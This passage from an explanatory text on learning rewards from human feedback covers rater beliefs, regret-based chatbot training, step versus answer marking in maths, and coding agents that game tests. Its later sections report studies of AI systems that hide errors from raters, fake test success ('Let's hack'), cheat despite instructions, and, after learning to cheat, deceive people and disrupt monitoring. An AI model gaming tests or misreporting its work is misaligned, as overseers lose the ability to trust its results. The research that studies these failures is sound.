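Partial return predicts that both raters will choose A about 73% of the time, because A is one step shorter. Regret predicts the same percentages as bootstrapped return, because both clips start in the same cell. But an algorithm that assumes regret infers something different from the choices.

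The algorithm takes the mistaken rater's preference for A as a sign that going left was the better decision. Marklund and Van Roy suppose that the algorithm has information about the wall and treats the rater as having it too. The preference then makes sense only if the rater wants the robot at the left edge. If all the other rewards stay the same, being at the edge has to be worth 9 points, which is what the rater thought it was worth because of the treasure. With that reward, the trained robot goes left and stays there.

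An algorithm that assumes partial return does no better. If the rater judges by regret, the algorithm learns the advantages the rater believes in and uses them as rewards. Pushing against the left wall then carries no penalty, so the robot pushes forever, like the agent in the corridor after the new wall went up.

### Fitting rewards and expectations separately

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is an algorithm that learns two functions. The function r gives the rewards, and V gives the future reward the rater expects from each state. A clip's score is its bootstrapped return, the sum of its rewards plus V for its last state. The algorithm fits both functions to the rater's verdicts, then trains the agent on r alone. The mistaken rater's high expectations for cell 0 go into V, so they don't affect the training, and the robot uses its own knowledge of the grid to reach the treasure.

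The verdicts can separate the two functions because a clip collects rewards at every step but ends only once. Suppose the robot goes from cell 1 to cell 0 in one clip, and in another it does the same, then returns to cell 1 and enters cell 0 again. Both clips end in cell 0, so the rater's hopes for that cell add 9 to both scores, giving −1 + 9 = 8 for the shorter clip and −3 + 9 = 6 for the longer one. The mistaken rater therefore picks the shorter clip about 88% of the time. A rater who wanted the robot in cell 0 for its own sake should prefer the longer clip, which visits that cell twice.

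Researchers who infer goals from people's actions have tried to correct for false beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reports that a standard method could not learn accurate rewards from users who misunderstood how their actions affected the world. The paper's algorithm estimated those beliefs first, then learned the rewards accurately. But in simulations for *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), the error in the learned reward stayed small if the false belief barely changed what the person did.

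Marklund and Van Roy expect choices between clips to require weaker assumptions than demonstrations. A demonstration shows only what a person does, but a choice between clips also shows something about whether they liked the result. Marklund and Van Roy's algorithm does not need to infer that the rater believes there is an exit.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works. People can express preferences between clips but not between whole futures, which run forever and may depend on chance. The theorem connects the two kinds of preference.

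The first axiom is that some reward function r captures the rater's preferences between futures. Future F is at least as good as future G exactly when

lim (γ → 1) [E_F(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − E_G(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)] ≥ 0

E_F and E_G are the expected totals in the two futures, and γ is the discount. Letting γ approach 1 makes it possible to compare totals that would otherwise be infinite.

The second axiom concerns how the rater judges a clip h. The rater imagines that the agent will continue with some policy π, in a world that responds according to some rule P, and prefers the clip with the better imagined future:

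h ≽ h′ exactly when (h, then π in P) ≽ (h′, then π in P)

The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as". Neither π nor P has to be realistic, so P can include an exit that isn't there. If both axioms hold, the theorem guarantees two things:

1. There is a pair of functions r and V whose bootstrapped returns rank all clips as the rater does.
2. In every such pair, r also ranks all futures as the rater does.

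Developers need the second part, because their algorithm could find any of these pairs.

Marklund and Van Roy prove the first part by subtracting from every reward the long-run average that the rater expects. The total over an endless future is then finite. It equals the total within the clip plus V(end), the total the rater expects after the clip's last state.

For the second part, suppose two reward functions both fit the rater's choices. We consider only clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels, and rescale both functions so that the worst step is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Suppose some other step is worth 0.6 under the first function and 0.4 under the second. A long clip split evenly between the best and worst steps averages 0.5 under both. An equally long clip that repeats the other step scores higher than this under the first function and lower under the second, so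 the two functions can't both fit the same choices. They must therefore give every step the same reward, apart from the scale and a constant added to all rewards.

Long clips also solve the earlier problem with gambles. If a rater scores single rounds by their results, the scores can't show whether an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 is worth taking. But a clip with one win and one loss totals 1 if the prize is 11 and −1 if it is 9, so comparing it with a clip of two safe rounds shows whether the gamble is worthwhile.

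### Two simulated raters with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, which earned a reward of 1 per step. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the grid wrapped around, so it placed a high value on the other corners.

Each clip was a random walk of three steps, and the raters chose by bootstrapped return with the usual logistic errors. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from either rater's choices. In this 25-cell world, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would take a person 20 hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed, 750 comparisons an hour.

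Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied a rater's values by 2, 4 or 8. If two clips end in equally valuable states, one extra point of reward raises the chance of choosing a clip from 50% to 73%. If the clip already has an eight-point advantage because of where it ends, the extra point raises the chance only from 99.97% to 99.99%, a difference that is almost impossible to detect.

The researchers had made the test harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same cell. When they used only those pairs, learning was faster, especially with large values, because the rater's expectations cancelled out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same effect, since its complete runs begin and end in the same state.

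### What the theorem requires

The proof uses clips of any length, with steps in any order, including some no agent could produce, such as a robot jumping between distant cells. Real clips may not contain enough information. For example, if every clip lasted one step in a world without chance, each action in a given state would always lead to the same next state, and the verdicts would reveal only the sum of the action's reward and the next state's value. Clips of different lengths can separate the two. The rate of errors also helps, as with gambles, if people err as the logistic formula predicts.

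The theorem leaves a constant undetermined, which could also cause trouble because it can depend on the rater's beliefs. The constant makes no difference in an endless task, where every policy receives it at every step. But if the agent can end the task and the constant stops when it does, the agent could learn to finish too early or never finish, as with the inaccurate advantages in the van studies.

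The second axiom also excludes raters who believe a clip can permanently change the long run. In the van's town, a delivery and a collision with a sheep both end the trip, so a rater who regards both as final violates the axiom. Marklund and Van Roy offer a workaround that adds imaginary states and actions, and demonstrate it for a rater who ignores the future altogether.

The most important question is whether raters judge by bootstrapped return at all. The table shows which algorithms can recover a suitable reward function from unlimited data. For raters who judge by regret, the analysis assumes that the algorithm knows how the world really works.

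| How the rater judges | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped algorithm can set V to zero to handle a rater who ignores the future, but none of the three algorithms can handle a rater who judges by regret and has false beliefs. Suppose a clip shows the robot pushing left in cell 0 and staying there. A rater who scores results sees a wasted step, but one who scores decisions may still approve, because they wrongly believe that pushing left should take the robot to the treasure. The algorithm then learns that pushing against the wall is good.

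The van raters' choices fell about midway between those predicted by regret and by bootstrapped return, but these raters knew the rules of their town. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a third function for the state where a clip starts. That would cover raters who credit progress, as long as they judge it by where the agent actually ended up.

Their model also gives each rater one fixed set of beliefs, but real raters learn from the clips they watch. Someone who watches the robot bump into the left wall a few times will probably stop believing in the exit, so the model would need different versions of V for their early and late verdicts. It would also need different versions of V for raters who disagree about the grid, although all of them could share the same r.

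Nobody has yet tested the method on people. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left tests with people for future work. They tested a similar model with their tunnels, but that model assumes that the rater knows how the world works and expects the best possible play.

### An elf, a cookie and a slippery edge

The theory assumes that people's beliefs about the world affect their feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment, described in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Their 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across maps full of holes. Everyone had the same goal, to reach the cookie without falling.

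Each participant saw maps of either dry grass or ice and snow. The researchers then told them, at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out what would happen. The researchers measured their beliefs by asking how likely she was to slip on a route along the edge.

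Participants then gave three types of feedback, with five maps for each:

- **Comparisons:** They chose between two routes, one planned for stable ground and one for slippery ground.
- **Corrections:** They dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- **Interventions:** They placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped Elfie and made her plan a new route from there.

For each type, the researchers measured how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the perceived risk of slipping. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

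| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "stable" message on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect of perceived risk on caution in feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the message through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 95% interval for that effect | −0.92 to −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| Remaining effect of the message | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The effect through perceived risk is the product of the two effects above it, which on the grass maps is −1.33 × 0.45, or about −0.59. Adding this to the remaining effect gives the message's total effect, which was to make feedback about one standard deviation less cautious on both kinds of map. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of that total on grass and a third on ice.

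The remaining effect may reflect beliefs about the ground that a single question didn't capture. But one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which could have changed how much people cared about safety as well as what they believed. The researchers tried to avoid this by describing the ground without telling people which route to choose. The split between the two effects is less certain than the total because the researchers randomised only the messages, not the perceived risk.

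The researchers found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. The effects may still have differed, but the result gives developers little reason to hope that switching from comparisons to corrections would remove the influence of false beliefs. The researchers didn't train an agent, so they couldn't measure how much damage those beliefs would do.

A developer could also ask raters about their beliefs directly. *RENEW* (2026) proposes showing people imagined clips and asking which is more realistic, separately from which they would prefer. Someone who wants a robot to arrive quickly may prefer a clip in which it teleports through a wall, even though they know this is impossible. *RENEW* uses the answers to teach an AI system how the world works. In the treasure grid, the same question would identify the rater who believes in the exit.

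### Expecting too much or too little of the agent

Raters can also be wrong about how capable the agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A perfect driver should take the short road, but a clumsy one should not.

Suppose the short road is worth 9 points, the long one 5, and a fall −100. A rater who expects a fall on 1% of trips values the short road at 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.9 and prefers it. A rater who expects a fall on 10% of trips values it at −1.9 and prefers the long road. The two raters have the same objective, and each estimate would be correct for a different car. If the first rater trains the clumsy car, it will learn to take the short road along the cliff.

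Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the regret model's advantage, which assumes perfect play from then on, with one based on how the rater expects the trained agent to act. Ideally, raters' expectations would match what the agent can do after training. In a simplified setting with one-step clips and no random errors in the verdicts, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ reduces the trained agent's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 100 times the original error.

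The experiment used simulated raters on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. Some of the agent's moves were random, and the raters assumed either the true share of random moves or a different one. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Random moves the rater expects | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
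| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but with 10% random moves, raters who expected a perfect agent got better results than raters who were right. Agents that moved randomly more often did worse when raters expected a perfect agent, because they learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

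Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on such beliefs. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the rules and overtook safely. A second group saw a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time and the other drove more cautiously.

Participants who saw the crash preferred more cautious driving than those who saw the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no video.

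The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Comments about the car's skills were also more negative after the crash video, which suggests the video changed beliefs about the car. But it might also have reminded people how much they dislike crashes, and the experiment can't rule that out.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations and regularly showing them its current behaviour. The examples have to be representative, because a developer who left out the failures could steer the raters' verdicts. Such information would also help with the method of Assmus and colleagues, which assumes that raters can predict, to within a fixed error, how the agent in the clip will do later. In that method, the prediction has less weight when the clips are longer.

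Marklund and Van Roy's method would not need raters to be right about the agent, because the imagined policy π in their second axiom can be as wrong as the imagined world P. If the method works as intended, a rater's low opinion of the car's driving lowers V for the cliff road and leaves the reward for arriving quickly unchanged. The car would then have to learn during training, preferably in a simulator, how often it falls.

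### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the rater can see everything that matters to the reward. In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the rater can't, using an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, and a rater who sees no error may think that it never tried the installation. If a failure loses 5 points and hiding it loses another 5, the assistant is rated higher for hiding it whenever the rater thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues prove that if standard training on such feedback produces a suboptimal policy, that policy must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. An algorithm given the rater's beliefs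 can sometimes recover the true objective, but in other cases even unlimited data isn't enough. For example, if a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages are switched off, the rater's choices reveal only an average of what the two outcomes are worth.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the idea of interpreting feedback according to what the rater thought had happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it. An algorithm that accounted for this illusion could infer that the raters wanted the ball grasped and reward that instead. Lang and Forré work out in theory when this is possible. They also suggest using large AI models to represent what raters believe,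 since nobody can write those beliefs down in full, but they have not tested this.

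## Marking a language model's answer or its steps

A user can write back after a chatbot replies, so raters who compare replies are judging part of an unfinished conversation. A rater may prefer a reply because it is good in itself or because of where it takes the conversation, and a single choice doesn't show which.

### One reply as one action

The rater usually reads a conversation that ends with a message from the user and picks the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning terms, the conversation so far is the state and a whole reply is one action, so each clip has only one step. The developer fits a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

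This training ignores later turns, as if the discount factor were 0. Knox and colleagues (2023) call that decision unexplained for systems that hold conversations, such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow. The verdicts can't be used to choose a discount factor, because a one-step clip has no later rewards to discount. The reward model is therefore the same for every discount factor, although the choice often changes which policy is best.

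Suppose a user writes that the printer has stopped working. The chatbot can ask which printer it is (reply A) or guess the cause (reply B). Solving the problem adds 10 points, and making the user answer a question subtracts 1. The guess is right half the time, and the user gives up if it is wrong. Once the user names the printer, the chatbot always solves the problem.

| Reply | Reward for this reply alone | Total including later turns | Advantage |
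|---|---|---|---|
| A asks a question | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| B guesses | 5 | 5 | −4 |

A rater who scored only the reply itself would prefer the guess, but one who judges by regret chooses the question over it about 98% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the question four points above the guess. Training ignores later turns, but the trained chatbot still asks the question because the rater has already taken those turns into account.

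Knox and colleagues therefore propose reading the scores as advantages, which identify the right action whatever the discount factor. Developers then no longer have to treat a conversation as ending after one reply. The program and the resulting chatbot stay the same. The proposal assumes that chatbot raters judge by regret, but Knox and colleagues cite human evidence for this only from the delivery van task.

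The interpretation matters in practice if a developer wants to train a chatbot on whole conversations by adding up the scores for each turn. As in the corridor example, the verdicts don't determine the overall level of the scores. If the scores were too high at every turn, the chatbot could get a higher total by asking one question after another than by fixing the printer.

Knox and colleagues would rather use the regret model to learn a true reward function from the verdicts in such training. But the known method for doing this must re-estimate the best possible behaviour each time the reward function changes, which is hard for a large language model.

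### Putting regret into the training

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, uses regret to train the language model directly. Its method, RePO, is a variation on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than a fixed earlier copy, the reference model, is. It adjusts the model so that preferred replies score higher than rejected ones.

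RePO also considers who wrote the reply. It defines the regret of a step as the best total still reachable before the step, minus the total to expect if the same writer takes the step and carries on. In terms of probabilities, this becomes

regret = −α [log(p / p_ref) − D]

Here p is the probability that the trained model would take this step, p_ref is the reference model's probability, and α is a scaling constant. D measures how far the writer's later choices depart from the trained model's. A step has high regret if the trained model is less likely than the reference model to take it, or if the writer's later choices tend to differ greatly from the trained model's. When the writer's probabilities are unknown, a simpler version assumes that the writer would always have produced exactly this text.

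Under Knox and colleagues' definition, regret would rank two complete answers to the same question in the same order as their total rewards, because both answers start from the same text, both end, and nothing random happens in between. RePO can rank them differently because it accounts for how each writer was likely to continue.

The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on about 16,000 pairs of chatbot replies and over 60,000 pairs of maths solutions. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels. The chat scores are percentages of comparisons won, and another AI model judged the comparisons. MATH is a set of competition problems.

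| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, but it beats KTO, which doesn't use regret, in only two. Its lead over DPO in maths is uncertain because the researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and gave it ten times the learning rate of the other methods. In another of their experiments, DPO with the larger model also scored 63.7 on MATH, seven points higher than in the main comparison.

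The other experiment tested whether RePO already treats an unfinished solution as worse than a finished one. The researchers cut the endings off correct solutions and added pairs that labeled the complete version as better. With the smaller model, the extra pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 72.6% to 77.7%. RePO's score hardly changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%, which suggests that it had little to learn from them.

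GPT-5-mini scored the chatbot replies and a program checked the maths answers, so no person gave any of the verdicts. The results therefore show that a regret formula can be useful in training, but they don't show that people judge text by regret.

### Two errors that cancel

In mathematics, people can mark the result and the method separately. Suppose a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15. A language model works out how many are left:

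1. The teacher starts with 5 × 12 pens.
2. 5 × 12 = 50.
3. 50 − 15 = 45.

The teacher starts with 60 pens, and 50 − 15 is 35. The first error makes the count ten too low and the second adds ten back, so the final answer of 45 is right. A program that checks only the answer gives the solution full marks.

Anyone marking the steps must decide what makes a step good. They can judge a step by whether it is valid in itself or by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A program can estimate that likelihood by having a model finish the solution many times from the same point and counting the right answers, a technique that Math-Shepherd popularised. The percentages below are invented.

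| Step | Valid in itself? | Attempts from here that reach 45 |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher starts with 5 × 12 pens | Yes | 90% |
| 5 × 12 = 50 | No | 10% |
| 50 − 15 = 45 | No | 100% |

If reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the last column gives the value of each situation under the model that finishes the solutions. The change from one row to the next is the step's advantage over that model's usual choices. The second error raises the chance of success by 90 percentage points, so it gets the highest mark in the solution.

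A valid step can get a poor mark for the opposite reason. If the solution began by adding 12 five times, and the model often got long sums wrong, the chance of success might fall to 60% even though the model had made no mistake yet.

Automatic labels often measure the chance of success. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) stores this chance as a percentage, whereas human labels for steps are usually 0 or 1. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers, uses it to estimate the chance of success after each step, and looks for the first large drop in that estimate.

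*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such labels by proving that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step-level reward. These labels suit a developer who wants only right answers and sees the reasoning as a means to them. A model that tutors maths also has to explain the method correctly, so its developer needs labels for whether each step is valid.

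### Early comparisons of answer marks and step marks

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared marking a model's answers with marking its steps on GSM8K, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They counted wrong answers, then had people check the solutions with right answers for wrong reasoning. They trained some models to imitate solutions written by people. They gave others five worked examples, then trained them on their own solutions that reached the right answer.

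Each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. In some tests the most common answer was chosen, and in others a reward model helped to choose. The reward model was trained either on final answers or on people's marks for each step.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
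| People's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training a model on answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training it to imitate people, but more of the right answers from answer-only training came from faulty reasoning. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly concluded that he uses 12 masks in two days, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

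The figures for reasoning are rough because raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

The reward model trained only on answers matched people's marks for steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer marks it had been trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising bad steps was easier for the model than working out the answer itself. Judging the steps helps to predict whether the answer is right if bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. They warn that maths may be unusual in this way, since in other settings a bad method can still score well. Manipulating users, for example, could raise their reported satisfaction.

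Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step marks, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. They used these to train a reward model based on GPT-4. When this model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and maths exams, picking from 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers.

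The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which the models being compared learned from the same solutions. They used the large step-trained model in place of human markers, and step marks again worked better than answer marks. They think this is because a step mark shows where a solution went wrong. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues had collected too few step marks to find much difference in final answers.

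These scores measure how often the chosen solution had the right answer, not whether its reasoning was sound. The study is therefore good evidence that marking steps helps to select right answers, but only indirect evidence that it improves reasoning. The study also didn't use the marks to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### What the human markers were asked to judge

Neither study asked people only whether steps were valid. Uesato and colleagues' markers had to find the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step that had to be undone to reach the right answer, so even a true step could count as a mistake.

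Lightman and colleagues used three labels for steps. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. This let them decide later whether progress should count. The score was 78.2% when they treated neutral steps as good and 77.4% when they treated them as bad, so the distinction made little difference to the choice of solutions.

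The researchers also gave their markers the correct final answer, to help them clear up their own misunderstandings. Knowing the answer could have made the markers more lenient towards the steps of a successful solution, much as a patient's survival improved the ratings in Baron and Hershey's experiments. But only about 14% of the solutions they marked ended correctly, because the researchers mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers. The data therefore offered few chances to learn about errors that cancel out.

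Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who marks individual steps may still be judging what those steps lead to, as the annotators for *CUARewardBench* did.

### Right answers with bad reasoning in current training

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Persuasive writing can't make the program accept a wrong answer, but the program does accept a correct answer reached through errors that cancel out. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had an AI judge check solutions with correct answers from three language models and found an invalid step in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained one model on answers alone, it got more answers right, but the share of correct answers with bad reasoning stayed at around 30%.

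They then tried treating such solutions as wrong. The model eventually did better on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths exam, but improved more slowly at first. Early in training, a model produces few sound solutions, so flawed ones that reach the right answer are often the only successes it can learn from.

Their remedy gives a sound solution 1 point, a flawed solution with the right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. Suppose one of eight attempts is sound, one is flawed and six are wrong. The average is −0.625, so the flawed attempt scores above average and the algorithm encourages it. If five attempts are sound later in training, one is flawed and two are wrong, the average is 0.375 and the algorithm discourages the flawed attempt. In tests on maths and science questions, this method did better than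 answer-only training at nearly every stage, and the share of flawed solutions fell.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used written marking criteria instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria for each problem, such as checking a condition before dividing or explaining how one step follows from another. The criteria had to allow any valid method. The researchers trained a smaller model to mark whole solutions from 0 to 10 by these criteria, then used its marks as the reward for another model.

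They then gave the trained model 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Reward during training | Solved with the right answer | Solved with the right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Written criteria | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The criteria also reduced what Mang and colleagues call "miracle steps", where the right result appears without a proper derivation. In the solutions they examined, the number of these steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

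Many miracle steps may come from memory. The researchers asked an answer-trained model for answers without any working and looked at its 64 most likely ones. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its solution was flawed in another way. A model that has memorized the answer can receive the full reward despite a poor derivation.

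Larger models had the problem too. On a small set of problems chosen because they had produced such failures before, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Both are OpenAI models from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 have this problem.

These studies are good evidence that marking the reasoning still helps small models in maths. They are weaker evidence that written criteria help, because Gemini wrote the criteria, supplied the example marks and judged the final reasoning. Mang and colleagues found that Gemini's judgements generally agreed with those of human experts and didn't favour their model, but did not test whether Gemini's marks would have worked as well without the criteria.

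### Can answer checks replace step marks?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally harder than learning from steps. The amount of data needed may differ, but only by a factor that grows moderately with the length of the task. But more outcome data would not expose the pen solution, because its answer is right every time.

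*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses answer checks to train a checker instead of a problem solver. The checker writes out its reasoning, marks every step and then judges the final answer, but it is rewarded only for that last judgement. It still gets better at marking steps, much as Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained reward model did. The paper's explanation holds only if the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is correct, which it doesn't when errors cancel out.

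*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model used to mark steps can be biased and that the model being trained may learn to exploit it, so the paper looks for ways to add step marks while keeping the answer check. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also combines the two, using step scores to filter the solutions that a model trains on. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatically generated step labels can still be worse than labels from people or from a language model asked to judge.

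A program can check some steps directly, as it checks answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes this for tasks built from operations with known rules for their inputs and outputs. The paper notes that outside mathematics it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate its correctness from the outcome.

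## Coding agents that pass tests by forbidden shortcuts

A model that reaches the right sum through two errors may have been lucky, but some coding agents get full marks for unsound work that they planned. Coding agents write and run software to complete a task, and their marks usually come from tests, small programs that run the agent's code and check the result. An agent can pass by writing code that works, or by finding out what the tests check and producing only that.

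### A copied fix and a faked success

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If the classification is right, those runs don't show that the agent could solve the problems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes the audit in an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

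Programmers often look things up, and someone who only wanted the software repaired would have no complaint about a copied fix that worked. But a benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can solve problems, and a copied fix doesn't show that it can. The objection to copying looks like a dislike of the method, but it comes from wanting an informative score, an objective that the tests don't measure.

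Other shortcuts leave the software broken. Rogero quotes the written reasoning of an OpenAI model in training whose program kept running out of time. According to that reasoning, the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. The plan was therefore to skip the work and report success whenever the input was empty, and the reasoning ended with "Let's hack." Anyone who later relied on that program could get a report of success when it had done no work.

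Instructions that forbid shortcuts don't reliably prevent them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried several wordings in 2025. According to Rogero, METR found cheating in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 80% after adding "Please do not cheat." When METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had likely intended, the figure was 95%. The two most effective wordings lowered it to 70%, and one was a long appeal that mentioned research on Alzheimer's disease.

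Training may be part of the reason. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the reward, increasingly so as its training progressed.

### Four cells and one grade

A run can end in four ways, depending on whether the tests pass and whether the agent used a permitted method.

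| | Permitted method | Forbidden method |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The agent repairs the program | The agent tricks the tests |
| Tests fail | The agent tries to repair the program but can't | The agent tries to trick the tests but can't |

A developer may well prefer an honest failure to a pass obtained by a forbidden shortcut, because after an honest failure she at least knows that the program is still broken. A pass/fail grade can't express this preference, since it ranks every pass above every failure.

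A finer scale can record both the outcome and the means. A rater could give 3 for an honest repair, 2 for an honest failure, 1 for a trick that works and 0 for one that doesn't. But these marks don't record her reasons. Suppose she objects to tricks only because they hide broken software, while a colleague gives the same four marks because he wants no agent to interfere with the tests, whatever the result. If an agent then deleted a faulty test and delivered a working program, she would raise its mark and he would not. Because their earlier marks were identical, a reward model trained on them would predict the same mark from both raters.

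Adding up points for results and conduct loses information too. If passing earns 1 point and using a forbidden method loses 1, an agent that cheats and passes gets 0, as does one that follows the rules and fails. The score doesn't show whether the agent should learn to program better or stop cheating. Separate labels for outcome and conduct, like those in AgentRewardBench, preserve this distinction. Most training algorithms still need a single number, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give conduct relative to passing.

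Rewarding a trick can also do damage beyond the task. Rogero reports a 2025 Anthropic finding that models that learned to cheat on tests became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. One remedy is to tell the agent during training that shortcuts are acceptable. This moves a successful trick from the right-hand column of the table to the left, so the agent is rewarded for something it had permission to do. This worked better for Anthropic than some other remedies, but researchers don't understand well why it works, and they have found gaps in it.

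### A penalty works as a price

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing the tests, and honest work passes 40% of the time. A shortcut always passes, but a monitor detects it half the time, and the agent then loses 1 point.

Honest work: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Shortcut: 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

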